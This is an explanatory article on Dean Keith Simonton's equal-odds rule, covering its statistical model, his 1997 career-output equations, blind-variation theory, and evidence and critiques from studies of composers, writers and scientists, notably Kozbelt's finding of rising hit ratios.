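# The equal-odds rule: creative hits, total output, and what the link implies for high-volume AI research

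## What the equal-odds rule says

The equal-odds rule is the claim that a creator's successful works make up a roughly constant share of everything the creator produces, so the people who produce most tend to have the most successes. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, developed it from the 1970s onwards in studies of composers and psychologists. Other researchers have since applied it to neurosurgeons, brainstorming and creativity tests. According to the rule, prolific people's successes come largely from volume and chance, whereas most accounts of genius emphasise talent or skill that grows over the years. If successes come at a steady rate per attempt, AI systems that produce research cheaply and in bulk might match researchers who choose their problems with care. How far the rule supports that idea depends on exactly what it claims, which popular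 accounts often misstate.

Simonton works in historiometry, the statistical study of historical people and their works. *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his publications with summaries, describes the method as quantitative analysis of archival data to test general hypotheses about human behaviour. Most of the people studied are famous, and many are dead. People who released little and left no mark seldom enter the data.

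### Output, hits and eminence

Total output (T) is the number of finished works, such as papers, compositions or patents, that a creator released in the period under study. Abandoned ideas and unreleased drafts do not count. A hit is a work that passes a stated threshold of success, and H is the number of hits. The hit ratio is H/T.

The researcher sets the threshold for a hit, and thresholds vary a great deal. In a 1977 study of ten classical composers, Simonton used a citation criterion to divide their works into major and minor. Simonton (1991), in *Emergence and Realization of Genius*, identified the hits of 120 composers by how popular the music was. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, counted any paper with at least one citation as a hit, a much lower threshold than, say, being among the 1% most cited papers of a field and year. A hit ratio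 therefore means little without its threshold, and a ratio from one study does not apply to another. Some researchers use no threshold and define H as the total number of citations a person's papers have received, which makes H/T the average number of citations per paper.

Eminence is a creator's lasting reputation, which researchers measure, for example, by the space that reference works give to the person. In a 1984 study, Simonton took 2,026 scientists from three biographical dictionaries and measured their eminence in 23 ways, using histories, encyclopedias, ratings and rankings. The measures largely agreed (a composite of them had a reliability of 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and eminence correlated with citation counts, especially with the number of a scientist's publications that others had cited. Eminence is a poor substitute for the hit ratio because it describes a person rather than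 a single work and doesn't show how many attempts the person made.

### One claim about careers, another about differences between creators

According to the rule, the hit ratio shows no trend with age within a career. If a chemist publishes ten papers in the year she turns 40 and two in the year she turns 65, she can expect five times as many hits from the earlier year, but each paper has the same chance of being a hit. Her best work will probably come from her most productive years simply because she produces more work then.

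In a 1985 study of ten distinguished psychologists, Simonton compared this idea with three rivals, which he called expertise-acquisition, youthful-enthusiasm and peak-age. If skill accumulates, the hit ratio should rise over a career. If freshness matters most, it should fall, and if creators have a prime, it should rise and then fall. A flat ratio fits none of the three. The ratio also has to be flat within individual careers, because an average over many people can be flat while some improve and others decline.

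Under the equal-odds rule, the hit ratio is generally unrelated to total output across creators. This conflicts with two common intuitions, that people who publish a great deal do worse work on average because they cut corners, and that gifted people produce both more work and better work on average.

Either the claim about careers or the claim about differences between creators could be true while the other is false. If each scientist kept one hit ratio for life but the most prolific scientists had the lowest ratios, the career claim would hold and the claim about differences between creators would fail. If everyone's ratio doubled at 50, the career claim would fail, but lifetime ratios could still be unrelated to lifetime output.

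The comparison between creators matters because their output is so unequal. Hambrick (1998), summarizing Simonton's 1997 paper on creative careers, reports that in most fields the most productive tenth of contributors produce about half of all work, while the less productive half produce only about 15%. If hit ratios are unrelated to output, the most productive tenth should also have about half of the hits, even though each of their works is no more likely to be a hit than a colleague's.

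### Three names for the rule

In his 1977 study of composers, Simonton described quality as a probabilistic consequence of quantity. By 1985 he was calling this a "constant-probability-of-success model". Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, calls that term awkward and dates its replacement, "equal-odds rule", to a 2003 paper. However, the newer term already appears in the abstract of his 1997 paper. From 2010 he also used the term "equal-odds baseline". "Baseline" is more cautious because it makes chance the standard of comparison. Anyone who credits hits to expertise or youth has to show a pattern that chance and volume alone would not produce. All three names rest on Simonton's theory that creation is partly a blind search, in which people produce candidates without knowing which will succeed.

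### The model

Researchers now usually write the claim about differences between creators as an equation:

H = ρT + u

Here ρ (rho) is the average hit ratio in the group, and u is the individual deviation, the difference between a creator's actual hits and the number that the average ratio would give. There is no constant term, so the line starts at zero, where a creator with no works has no hits.

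Hits rise in proportion to output. A creator with 200 works has, on average, twice as many hits as a creator with 100, and the rate of hits per work doesn't fall even among the most prolific creators.

The hit ratio H/T, hits divided by total output, is uncorrelated with total output. Forthmann and Dumas treat this as a condition that data must meet for the baseline to hold.

The spread of hits (H) widens as total output (T) grows. Hit counts can differ by at most ten among people with ten works each, but by far more among people with 300. On a chart with output along the bottom and hits up the side, the points fan out toward the right, a prediction researchers call the "tilted funnel". It can be tested by fitting one line to the upper part of the cloud of points and another to the lower part. If the funnel is there, the upper line is steeper.

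The role of u is easier to see in a version of the model that Forthmann and Dumas fitted, H = ρTu, which multiplies by u instead of adding it. A creator with u = 1 has the typical hit ratio, one with u = 2 has double that ratio, and one with u = 0.5 has half. The same u makes a small difference to the number of hits in 20 works and a large one in 300, so the spread in hits widens into a funnel as total output grows.

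### Perfectionists, mass producers and strict equal odds

The model therefore allows for people with very different hit ratios. Researchers distinguish perfectionists, who release little but often succeed, from mass producers, who release a lot but rarely succeed. Hambrick tentatively suggests Mendel, with only eight papers, as a perfectionist and Picasso as a mass producer. Elsberg, one of 50 American neurosurgeons whose records Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed, is a clearer case. An earlier study had placed him among the ten most creative, using measures that depended heavily on how much each surgeon published. When the surgeons were ranked by u, with citations as the measure of quality, he came 42nd.

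Forthmann and Dumas point out that u combines a researcher's capacity for good work with luck, institutional advantages and anything else that raises or lowers one person's impact. The basic model cannot separate these, so it would be rash to treat u as talent. The model does rule out a link between u and output strong enough to make the hit ratio rise or fall with output. Perfectionists, who produce little but have high hit ratios, and mass producers, who produce a lot but have low ones, may still exist if enough prolific people with high ratios and unprolific people with low ones balance them.

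Strict equal odds is the stronger claim that every creator has the same hit ratio, so that two people with the same output differ in hits only by luck. In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020) calculated how much hit counts would scatter around the line if this were true, and compared that with the scatter in published data. If a dataset fits the baseline but has more scatter than strict equal odds predicts, its creators differ in their hit ratios. Significantly less scatter would be strong evidence against the baseline itself.

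In this example, ρ is 1/30, so one work in thirty is a hit on average, and each work succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of at least one hit in T works is then 1 − (29/30)^T for a creator with the average ratio. In the last column of the table, half of the creators have a ratio of 1/60 and the other half have a ratio of 1/20, which still averages 1/30. "Spread" means the standard deviation of the number of hits among creators with the same output.

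| Works released (T) | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit, everyone at 1/30 | Spread, everyone at 1/30 | Spread, half at 1/60 and half at 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 49% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 2 | 87% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 10 | nearly 100% | 3.1 | 5.9 |

If each work has a 1-in-30 chance of being a hit, a creator with 20 works has about an even chance of having no hits. Thirty works produce one hit on average, but the chance of having none is still 36%. A creator with 300 works is almost certain to have at least one.

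The two columns for spread differ very little at 20 works, because the effect of luck is much larger than that of a threefold difference in hit ratio. The difference is clear only at 300 works. It is therefore hard to identify perfectionists from short careers. A researcher with one hit in 20 papers may have a true hit ratio of 1/20, or a ratio of 1/60 and some luck.

### The popular version

The baseline is weaker than strict equal odds, under which the average paper of any scientist has the same chance of making an impact as the average paper of any other scientist. A common retelling gives the strict version. In the two-ratio example, a scientist from the stronger half has a 64% chance of at least one hit in 20 papers and a scientist from the weaker half has a 29% chance, but the baseline still holds as long as both kinds are equally common at every level of output.

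Popular writers also tend to turn the rule into advice. Scott H. Young (2023), who writes about learning, concludes that the most important determinant of creative success is "simply how much work you produce". Simonton's own figures support a weaker claim. According to Hambrick, he put the correlation between quantity and quality at 0.5 to 0.7. Squaring those figures shows that output is associated with between a quarter and a half of the variation in hits. The rest must come from differences in hit ratio and from luck.

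Both parts of the equal-odds rule concern comparisons, either between periods of a career or between more and less prolific people, so one person's lifetime total can't illustrate them. The Next Web (2014) calls Paul Erdős perhaps the best example of the rule because he wrote some 1,500 papers, most of them now forgotten, but this shows only that a great mathematician can publish a lot of minor work.

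### Why hits and output correlate in any case

Many discussions of the rule start from the finding that people with more works have more hits. On its own this is weak evidence, because hits are part of total output. Even if the number of misses a person releases were unrelated to the number of hits, H and T would still correlate. In that case, if the variance of misses were three times that of hits, the correlation would be 0.5, the bottom of the range that Simonton gave.

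Hits and total output can also be strongly correlated when the hit ratio falls steeply as output grows. Suppose creators in some field averaged one hit plus one more for every 40 works, or H = 1 + T/40. Average hits would rise in a straight line with output, but the hit ratio would fall from 7.5% at 20 works to 4.2% at 60 and 2.8% at 300, so the equal-odds rule would be false.

Comparing H/T with T is a more telling test because it would immediately reveal the decline in this invented field. But hit ratios are very noisy for people with few works. In the 1/30 example, half of those with 20 works have a ratio of zero, so a study needs many people or long careers. Incomplete records can also bias the result, because minor works are more likely than famous ones to be missing from catalogues. Each missing minor work lowers a creator's recorded output and raises their recorded hit ratio. With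 enough of these omissions, creators with low recorded output will seem to have produced better work than they did.

Even if H/T were unrelated to T in these records, we would not know what happens when someone makes a researcher produce more. The people in the records chose how much to produce, under whatever pressures they faced. Some published more because an early hit had brought them money and assistants. They had also already selected which work to release. Simonton notes that a creator must often begin by judging what is worth communicating to others.

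If a researcher finishes 40 papers and releases the 20 she thinks best, with a hit ratio of 1/30, her expected number of hits is 0.67. Releasing all 40 would double that to 1.33 if her judgment was no better than chance, but would raise it only to 1 if the papers she held back were half as likely to be hits as the others. Her record of 20 released papers would look the same in both cases, because it doesn't include the papers she held back.

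## Simonton's explanation: creation as partly blind search

Simonton's explanation of the equal-odds rule begins with the claim that creators can judge an idea once they have tried it but are often poor at predicting which ideas will work. In the extreme case, the researcher who releases 20 of her 40 papers cannot tell which will succeed, so she gains nothing by choosing among them. If this difficulty lasts throughout a career and is about equal for prolific and unprolific people, the number of hits should depend mainly on the number of attempts.

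### Blind variation and selective retention

Simonton took the idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention in a 1960 paper. A thinker produces candidate ideas without knowing which will succeed, tests them and keeps the ones that work. Campbell called the candidates "thought trials", and most of them happen only in the thinker's head. Gabora (2013), a critic of the theory, describes a cycle in which the creator alters an idea in many ways, selects the best versions and starts again from those. Simonton traces the basic idea back to the philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1855 that "the only hope of success is to multiply the chances".

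A variation is blind if the creator does not know beforehand how useful it will be. It need not be random. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe can try every number in order. This search is systematic but still blind, because the order is unrelated to which number opens the safe. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that the thinker has no good grounds for expecting success. For years Simonton equated blind variations with random ones and called the theory Darwinian. He withdrew both claims in his 2022 review, noting that Campbell had neither required randomness nor cited Darwin.

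Knowledge can also narrow a blind search. According to Simonton, when James Watson was working out how the four DNA bases fit together inside the double helix, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right, so each had about one chance in four. A palaeontologist digging at a site that may have no fossils has much less to guide the search. Watson's knowledge shortened his search, but he still had to try the arrangements to find the one that fitted.

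If the theory is right, creators working on a single project should produce many ideas that come to nothing, their later ideas should be no better on average than their earlier ones, and they should sometimes go back to a version they had put aside. Simonton finds both unused ideas and returns to earlier versions in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He accepts that one case cannot confirm a general theory, and says his would fail if highly creative people usually had their best ideas on the first try.

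Simonton had already argued that chance plays a large role in independent discoveries, which two or more people make separately. His *Select Publication Abstracts* reports a 1978 study in which the frequency of these coincidences closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected from many attempts that each have a small chance of success. A 1979 study of 579 independent discoveries found more support for chance than for individual genius or the spirit of the times. Both studies concern coincidences between people, so they don't show whether a scientist's fortieth paper is as likely to succeed as her tenth.

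### The 1997 model

To explain how output changes over a career, Simonton built a mathematical model, which he set out in full in *Creative productivity* (1997). According to Hambrick, a creator starts with a certain number of possible combinations of ideas, only some of which are workable. The number of workable combinations is m, the person's creative potential. At any time each of them is unused (x), in development (y) or finished (z), so:

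m = x + y + z

At the start of the career all the combinations are unused. They then move through the stages at two rates, the ideation rate a and the elaboration rate b. If t is the number of years since the career began, three equations describe the movement:

dx/dt = −ax

dy/dt = ax − by

dz/dt = by

The first equation means that people use up their potential fastest when they have the most of it left. In the second, the number of ideas in development rises as new ones arrive and falls as the creator finishes them. The third means that people finish work fastest when they have the most ideas in development. Simonton's reason is that they can then work on several projects at once, and each project helps with the others.

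The first equation has the solution x = me^(−at), where e is the constant 2.718. If a is 0.04, the unused stock shrinks by about 4% a year. Putting this into the second equation, and starting with nothing in development, gives:

y = am/(b − a) × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

Finished works appear at the rate by, so yearly output is:

c(e^(−at) − e^(−bt)), where c = abm/(b − a)

This formula holds when a and b differ. Simonton had already used the same curve in his 1991 work on composers. Output starts at zero because the creator has not yet developed anything. It rises as ideas accumulate in development, then falls as the stock of unused ideas runs low. In the model, this late decline occurs even without any loss of ability.

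Output peaks when the slope of the curve is zero, which happens when ae^(−at) = be^(−bt). Solving for t gives:

t = ln(b/a)/(b − a)

Rates of a = 0.04 and b = 0.05 a year produce a career of typical shape. Output peaks after ln(1.25)/0.01, or 22.3, years, so a person who starts at 20 is most productive at about 42. The table shows this person's career with m = 300, assuming each work uses one combination. The last column applies the hit ratio of 1/30 from the earlier example.

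| Years into career | Unused (x) | In development (y) | Finished (z) | Works per year | Hits per year at 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 201 | 77 | 22 | 3.8 | 0.13 |
| 22.3 (peak) | 123 | 98 | 79 | 4.9 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 61 | 80 | 160 | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 27 | 49 | 224 | 2.5 | 0.08 |

These figures match published descriptions of real careers well. Scientific American puts the peak of output in the late 30s or early 40s, and expected output at 80 at about half of the peak. In the table, output after 60 years is half of the peak. *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life?*, a short account of the model from UC Davis, Simonton's university, reports that older people also produce more per year than they did in the first decade of their careers. The same is true in the example, with 2.5 works a year at the end against an average of 2.2 in the first ten years.

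Simonton takes a and b to depend on the field. Poets probably conceive and finish works faster than novelists, so they peak earlier. If both rates in the example doubled, the peak would come after 11 years instead of 22. Creative potential, m, does not appear in the formula for the peak, so it does not affect the timing. It raises or lowers the whole curve, and Simonton uses it to explain why some people produce far more than others at every stage of their careers. Someone who starts late should peak at a later age but after the same number of years.

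The good fit is only modest evidence that creators work through a fixed stock of ideas. Hambrick notes that ordinary polynomial curves can fit the data as well. Simonton prefers his equations because a and b have a psychological meaning, but he concedes that they do not correspond to known mental processes. Researchers also cannot measure m in advance and have to estimate it from work the person has already produced.

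### From output to hits

All of this concerns quantity. Nothing in the three equations requires a work from year 40 to be as good as a work from year 5. Simonton brings in the equal-odds rule as a further assumption: a constant share ρ of finished works are hits, so the number of hits per year is

ρc(e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

This is the output curve on a smaller scale. In the example, the creator can expect a hit about every six years at the peak and about every twelve years at the end. The assumption also requires roughly comparable works. Someone who writes songs when young and symphonies when old will appear to slow down unless researchers give the symphonies more weight.

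The model's best-known prediction is that a creator's best work will appear when output is highest, because those years offer the most chances of producing it. This is a weak forecast for any one person. In the example, only 22% of the works from a 60-year career fall within five years of the peak, so the best work has a 78% chance of falling outside that period. Because output declines slowly after the peak, the best work has a 50% chance of coming after year 29.

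Highly prolific people should also have their first hit earlier and their last hit later than others in their field, but their best work should come at about the same point in their careers. With m = 300, a person takes about 12 years to produce 30 works, the number expected to include one hit. With m = 600, it takes about 8 years. A greater supply of ideas can therefore explain an early success without a higher hit ratio.

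According to Scientific American, a person's single best work tends to appear at about the age when their output peaks. This agrees with the model but does not establish that the hit ratio is flat. If people were most energetic and most skilful at 42, they would produce more and better work at that age, and their best work would still tend to coincide with their peak output. The evidence counts more heavily against a steady rise in skill. If the hit ratio in the example rose in a straight line and doubled over the first 40 years, hits would peak at about year 32, ten years after output.

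### Why highly creative results are rare

Simonton later turned from careers to single ideas. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute over the theory had lasted so long because neither side had defined "creativity" or "blindness". Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, treats ideas as combinations and describes each by three quantities between 0 and 1. Initial probability is how readily the idea comes to mind. Utility is how fully it meets the requirements of the problem. Prior knowledge is how much the creator knew about that utility before trying the idea. He then defines:

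creativity = (1 − initial probability) × utility × (1 − prior knowledge)

A creative idea must therefore be original, useful and surprising to the person who has it. If an idea has an initial probability of 0.2, a utility of 0.8 and a prior knowledge value of 0.5, meaning that its creator had a fair hunch about it, its creativity is (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.32. The standard formula for solving a quadratic equation scores zero because a mathematician thinks of it at once and knows that it will work. A perpetual motion machine also scores zero, however ingenious, because it cannot work.

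Because the three criteria are multiplied, a low score on any one of them makes the product low, and very high products are rare. If originality, utility and surprise were independent and every value from 0 to 1 were equally likely, about one idea in 28 would have an average score above 0.8, but only about one in 640 would have a product above 0.8. Simonton concludes that scientists who want a larger number of highly creative ideas must accept many more uncreative ones, and that quality should increase with quantity both within careers and between scientists.

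This explains why most attempts fail, but not why the hit ratio should be constant. Multiplication can even magnify differences in skill. Suppose a paper is a hit only if it passes three independent tests, and a scientist has a 0.32 chance of passing each. Her hit ratio is 0.32³, or about 1/30. If experience raises each chance by a quarter, to 0.40, her hit ratio almost doubles, to about 1/16.

The definition also makes blindness part of creativity. A chemist who correctly predicts a valuable reaction gets a lower score than one who stumbles on it, because the first was less surprised. Other chemists may still cite both chemists' papers equally often, since citations and the other usual measures of a hit do not depend on how surprised the creator was. So a hit can result from foresight, even if every creative idea is partly blind by definition.

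### The objection from expertise

Several psychologists think Simonton greatly underestimates what creators learn. Anders Ericsson, who studied how people become experts, was among those who held that acquiring the knowledge for major work takes about ten years. Robert Weisberg attributes creative achievements to ordinary thinking and knowledge of a field. Aaron Kozbelt has challenged the equal-odds rule with data on composers. If creators learn from failures, plan projects and get better at recognising promising ideas, a larger share of their later works should succeed.

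The economist David Galenson makes a similar argument in HuffPost's *Old Age and Creativity in Art and Science*, using Darwin and Cézanne as examples. He calls such people experimental innovators, who build up knowledge and technique over decades and so do their greatest work late in life. The 1997 model doesn't allow for them, because m is fixed at the start of the career and later learning doesn't add to it.

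Part of Simonton's answer is that training comes first. In the 1997 model, the years spent acquiring knowledge help determine when a career begins, so the ten years could be over by then. This accounts for apprenticeship but not for learning from one's own published work. In *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, Simonton argued that creative skill might not develop as skill does in sport, games or musical performance, and reported that success among 59 opera composers did not simply rise with experience. A plausible reason for the difference is that scientists get no credit for repeating a discovery, while a violinist can practise the same concerto for years.

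He replies more fully that search can be partly blind and partly sighted. Knowledge guides creators as far as the edge of what their field understands. Chemists today, for example, would not explain a reaction with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released, so they rule the idea out without testing it. Beyond that edge, nobody can avoid mistakes. An idea can also be both moderately creative and moderately sighted. Once a discovery succeeds, it becomes ordinary expertise, so the creator has to look for something else still unknown.

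This is a reasonable account of research. In an analysis that Simonton cites, only about a quarter of scientific discoveries depended significantly on chance, as the discovery of penicillin did. The rest may still have involved blind search, since a carefully planned experiment can have an unpredictable result, but foresight could have played a large part in them. Simonton also accepts that scientists usually know more than artists about whether an idea will work.

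Partial foresight, however, does not by itself predict a flat hit ratio. Suppose a scientist has 30 ideas, one of which would lead to a hit. If she can recognise half of the 29 failures before starting on them, she will complete 15.5 projects on average, and her hit ratio will rise from 3.3% to 6.5%. The ratio will be flat at this higher level if she is as good at recognising failures at age 30 as at 60, but it will nearly double in mid-career if she learns to do so at 45.

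In Simonton's account, the ratio stays flat only if foresight stays the same with age or something else cancels its growth. Problems might get harder as a field advances, or experienced scientists might use their better judgment to attempt more ambitious work. People might also lose flexibility as fast as they gain knowledge. The theory of blind variation does not imply any of these, and there is no obvious reason they should exactly balance the gains from learning.

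The claim about differences between creators also requires that people with better foresight be neither more nor less prolific than others. Those with better foresight might release fewer works because they abandon weak projects early, which would give the least productive people the highest hit ratios. Or they might use the time saved to complete more good projects, which would give the most productive people the highest ratios. Partial foresight is compatible with either result.

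If foresight grows with experience, the rule should also hold less well in some fields than in others. Simonton ranks the sciences by how much their members agree on theories and methods, with physics at the top, followed by chemistry, biology, psychology and sociology. He thinks expertise matters more where agreement is stronger. Hit ratios should then be more likely to rise with experience in physics than in sociology, and least likely in the arts.

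In his 2022 review, Simonton gave up the claim that the equal-odds rule follows from blind variation and selective retention. Campbell's theory was about single thoughts, whereas the rule is about finished works. A paper contains many ideas that have already survived selection, along with a good deal of routine material, and other people decide whether it succeeds. Simonton now says he had no real justification for extending the theory from thoughts to works. Even for single thoughts, he sees no clear reason why the share of successes should stay constant when returns might diminish. Blind variation could therefore describe how people think accurately even if hit ratios rise or fall, and a constant hit ratio would not prove that people think this way.

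## Evidence from the lives of composers, writers and scientists

The theory of blind variation does not guarantee a constant hit ratio, so the evidence for the equal-odds rule has to come from records of what people produced. The oldest records come from the Belgian mathematician Quetelet, who in 1835 examined how the output of prominent French and English playwrights varied with age. Simonton cites this work to support the claim that the share of successes fluctuates randomly over a career instead of rising. However, fluctuation alone is weak support, because with only a few plays in each period of a writer's life, the ratio varies a lot by chance and a slow improvement would be hard to see.

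In 1954 the psychologist Wayne Dennis compared how much nineteenth-century scientists had published with their prominence in twentieth-century reference works. Those who had published more had better reputations. The rule would predict this, but a scientist's reputation doesn't show how many of their papers were excellent. A chemist with 200 papers could have earned her encyclopedia entry with one excellent paper or with twenty.

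### Ten composers and ten psychologists

In a 1977 study, Simonton divided the lives of ten eminent classical composers, including Mozart, into consecutive five-year periods. He measured output in each period first by complete works and then by themes, the separate melodies that make up a piece. For both measures, he separated major compositions from minor ones by whether later sources cited the music.

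The number of major compositions in a period depended on how much the composer wrote then. The hit ratio showed no trend with age, and Simonton found the same pattern whether he counted works or themes. Age and physical illness affected composers' total output, but public recognition, personal stress, war and civil unrest did not. In his 1985 study of ten distinguished psychologists, the hit ratio did not change with age either.

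Simonton found further support for the rule in the age curves for major and minor works, which had almost the same shape. When he removed the age trend from both, major and minor works still rose and fell together. Removing the trend matters because any two quantities that rise until 40 and then decline will be correlated, even if nothing else connects them. Comparing major works with minor ones also avoids counting hits as part of total output.

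But the numbers of major and minor works can rise and fall together while the hit ratio climbs. Suppose a composer writes 10, 20, 30 and 20 minor works in four successive decades, and 1, 4, 9 and 8 major ones. The correlation between the two counts is 0.88, yet the hit ratio rises from 9% to 29%. To test whether the ratio stays constant over a career, researchers have to calculate it for each period.

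### The timing of the first, best and last hits

In 1991 Simonton published two larger studies of when successes occur. The first covered 120 classical composers from the Renaissance to the twentieth century and defined hits by the popularity of the music. Simonton compared the composers' eminence, lifetime output and highest annual output with their ages at their first lesson, first composition, and first, best and last hits. He reported that his theory explained which of these measures were positively related, negatively related or unrelated.

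The most productive and eminent of the 120 composers had spent fewer years composing before their first lasting success. Higher output could explain this, since someone who writes twice as much each year will usually have a hit sooner. But higher output cannot explain why they had also spent fewer years in musical training before they began serious composition. Simonton took both findings as evidence against the view that great composers simply study harder and longer than others. They may have learned faster, in which case talent could have contributed to their early success along with output.

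The second study covered 2,026 scientists and inventors, apparently the people whose eminence Simonton had measured in 1984. He tested eight hypotheses about how the timing of a person's first, best and last contributions varies with field, age at career start, lifetime output and eminence. He reports that the data confirmed all eight, even after he allowed for possible distortions in the records.

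His career model predicts that prolific people do their best work at about the same point as anyone else. This fits well with Leonard Zusne's 1976 finding that the correlation between psychologists' eminence and their age at their most influential work was almost exactly zero.

We should also expect a correlation of zero if everyone's hit ratio rises at the same rate. In the earlier example, a hit ratio that doubled over 40 years moved the peak in hits from year 22 to year 32. The shift would be the same for someone with 300 potential works as for someone with 600. Best works would come later than the rule predicts, but still at the same age for prolific and unprolific people. The timing of three works in a career is therefore weak evidence on whether the hit ratio is flat.

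Some of the data on timing also do not fit the model. In a 1975 study of 420 writers from Western, Near Eastern and Far Eastern literatures, Simonton found that poets were most productive at a younger age than prose writers in all three traditions. He also found that more eminent writers reached their most productive age later, even after accounting for length of life, whereas the model predicts no difference by eminence.

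*One-Hit Wonders in Classical Music* (Kozbelt, 2006) compared 89 composers who had one hit with 89 who had several, using the number of recordings to identify hits. The one-hit composers peaked reliably earlier. Differences in lifespan could explain part of this gap, since a composer who dies at 35 has less time for a second hit and cannot have a late peak. If the gap remains among composers who lived equally long, the timing of a composer's best work depends on how successful the composer was.

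### Eighteen composers and a rising hit ratio

The most direct challenge to the claim about careers came two years earlier. Kozbelt (2004), in *Creativity Over the Lifespan in Classical Composers*, examined 18 eminent composers, including all ten from Simonton's 1977 study. He used a catalogue of their 6,560 known compositions and grouped the works into five-year periods. He measured music by its playing time, so the hit ratio was the share of minutes composed in each period that belonged to masterpieces.

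Kozbelt identified masterpieces in four ways. First he used all the works listed in Richard Halsey's 1976 guide to classical recordings, then only those to which Halsey gave one of his two highest ratings. For the other two measures, he used catalogues of recordings to rank each composer's works by number of recordings, and counted down from the top until he had about half of the composer's total playing time.

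Among the 18 composers Kozbelt studied, output peaked at about age 40, much as Simonton's career model predicts. But the hit ratio rose through early and middle life, peaked at about 53 and then declined slightly. When only the highest-rated works counted as hits, the ratio peaked at 65. When Kozbelt analysed the composers individually, 13 showed a reliable rise, and nobody's ratio fell over the career as a whole. Only Bach and Richard Strauss showed no trend with age. In earlier work on Mozart, Kozbelt found a correlation of 0.91 between age and annual hit ratio.

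He repeated the analysis in several ways to find out why his result differed from Simonton's. Each time he used regression, which estimates how well several factors together predict an outcome, to predict the hit ratio from age while controlling for productivity. The ratio rose with age in every analysis in the table.

| Analysis | Variation in hit ratio that the regression accounted for |
|---|---|
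| All 18 composers | 40% |
| Simonton's ten composers | 37% |
| The other eight composers | 41% |
| Arrangements, revisions and datable lost works included | 31% |
| Only the highest-rated works as hits | 19% |
| Melodies instead of whole works | 16% |
| Early periods of each career left out | 13% |

The figure for Simonton's ten composers rules out the simplest explanation, that Kozbelt had chosen different people. The last row shows that much of the rise comes early. John Hayes had already found in a study of 76 composers that almost all needed at least ten years of intensive study before their first masterpiece, so a hit ratio that includes student pieces is bound to start low. Simonton replied that training comes first. That would explain part of the rise, but the ratio still increased with age after Kozbelt left out the early periods.

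One of his results supports Simonton. In the main analysis, the amount a composer wrote in a given period did not predict the hit ratio, or share of masterpieces, once age was taken into account. Growing older, however, seems to have raised the standard of the music. The numbers of major and minor works also rose and fell together, though less closely than in most earlier studies, with a correlation of 0.36 against a typical range of 0.5 to 0.75.

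Kozbelt concludes that composers became better judges of which ideas were worth developing, but his data also fit other explanations. Composers may also have become more skilful at developing ideas, or turned to symphonies and operas, which may be more likely than songs and piano pieces to enter a guide to great recordings. A catalogue of finished works cannot show whether the hit ratio rose because better judgment prevented weak projects or because better technique improved the works themselves.

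The study also provides evidence on strict equal odds, the claim that every creator has the same hit ratio. Measured by Halsey's full list, lifetime hit ratios ranged from 0.18 for Handel to 0.70 for Wagner, with an average of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The composers averaged 364 works each. If they all had the same true ratio and their works were equally long, luck would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.03. Longer works count for more in this measure, which increases the role of luck. But even if each career amounted to only 50 equal works, luck would produce a standard deviation of 0.07, well below the observed 0.17, so these composers almost certainly differed in how often they succeeded.

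### The dispute after Kozbelt

Nobody has explained why the two studies disagree. Simonton lost his 1977 data through changes in computer technology, and his article gave few descriptive figures, some of which, such as the number of five-year periods, conflict with Kozbelt's. In a list of corrections to his publications, Simonton notes that the 1977 study predates modern methods of analysis. Kozbelt's study deserves more weight on composers because his data survive in greater detail and his result held under many different measures. Kozbelt describes his result as a single, though robust, violation of the rule.

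Simonton still defended the link between quantity and quality in *Scientific Creativity*, published 17 years after Kozbelt's study. Kozbelt found such a link among composers, but this is a weaker claim than the constant hit ratio and does not show that the ratio is constant.

According to *Theories of Creativity in Music*, a study of how students assess such theories, Kozbelt later argued that neither the chance account nor the expertise account fits the timing of composers' best works well. He preferred Galenson's division between experimental innovators, who peak late, and creators who plan their work and peak early. If both kinds exist, a group's average hit ratio will depend on how many of each it contains.

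Other evidence on careers in music is mixed. Hass and Weisberg studied 2,575 songs by five Broadway composers. They measured immediate popularity by how long the original show ran and lasting popularity by how many other artists recorded the song. Pacific Standard's *You Can't Hurry Greatness* reports that all five composers peaked late in their careers. Weisberg had long argued that creators learn from experience, so he had a stake in this result, as Simonton had in his.

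Simonton's own studies do not always show a constant ratio of hits to total output. In one that he describes in *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, the order in which composers wrote their symphonies did not predict how popular or important each one became, which fits the rule. In the article's main study, of 911 operas, success did not simply rise with experience. Simonton suggested that composers could suffer from too much specialisation and benefit from writing other kinds of music. The opera results are evidence against both steady improvement and a constant ratio, because success went up and down with experience.

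His study of last works is even harder to reconcile with the rule. Using 1,919 compositions by 172 composers, Simonton found that works written near the end of life were shorter and had simpler, less original melodies, but were more popular and more aesthetically significant. The pattern held after he allowed for age, eminence and total output. If popularity defines a hit, these composers' works were more likely to be hits near the end of life.

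### The limits of biographical records

A small sample can fail to show a trend that exists. Suppose each of ten creators releases 150 works in the first half of a career and 150 in the second, and the true hit ratio rises by half, from 1/30 to 1/20. On average, the group will have 50 hits in the first half and 75 in the second. A standard statistical test would miss this difference more than a third of the time. With only one creator, it would miss the difference about nine times in ten. The flat ratios that Simonton found for ten composers and ten psychologists are therefore compatible with a moderate improvement, especially where hits are rare.

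Group averages can also mislead because a pattern in the group may not hold for its members. *Age and outstanding achievement* (Simonton, 1988) lists the mistake of assuming that it does, called the compositional fallacy, among the field's main problems. For example, only people who live to 75 can contribute works at that age. If they had higher hit ratios than others all their lives, the group's ratio would rise at the end even though nobody had improved. Kozbelt guarded against this by measuring each composer against that composer's own average and by analysing careers one at a time.

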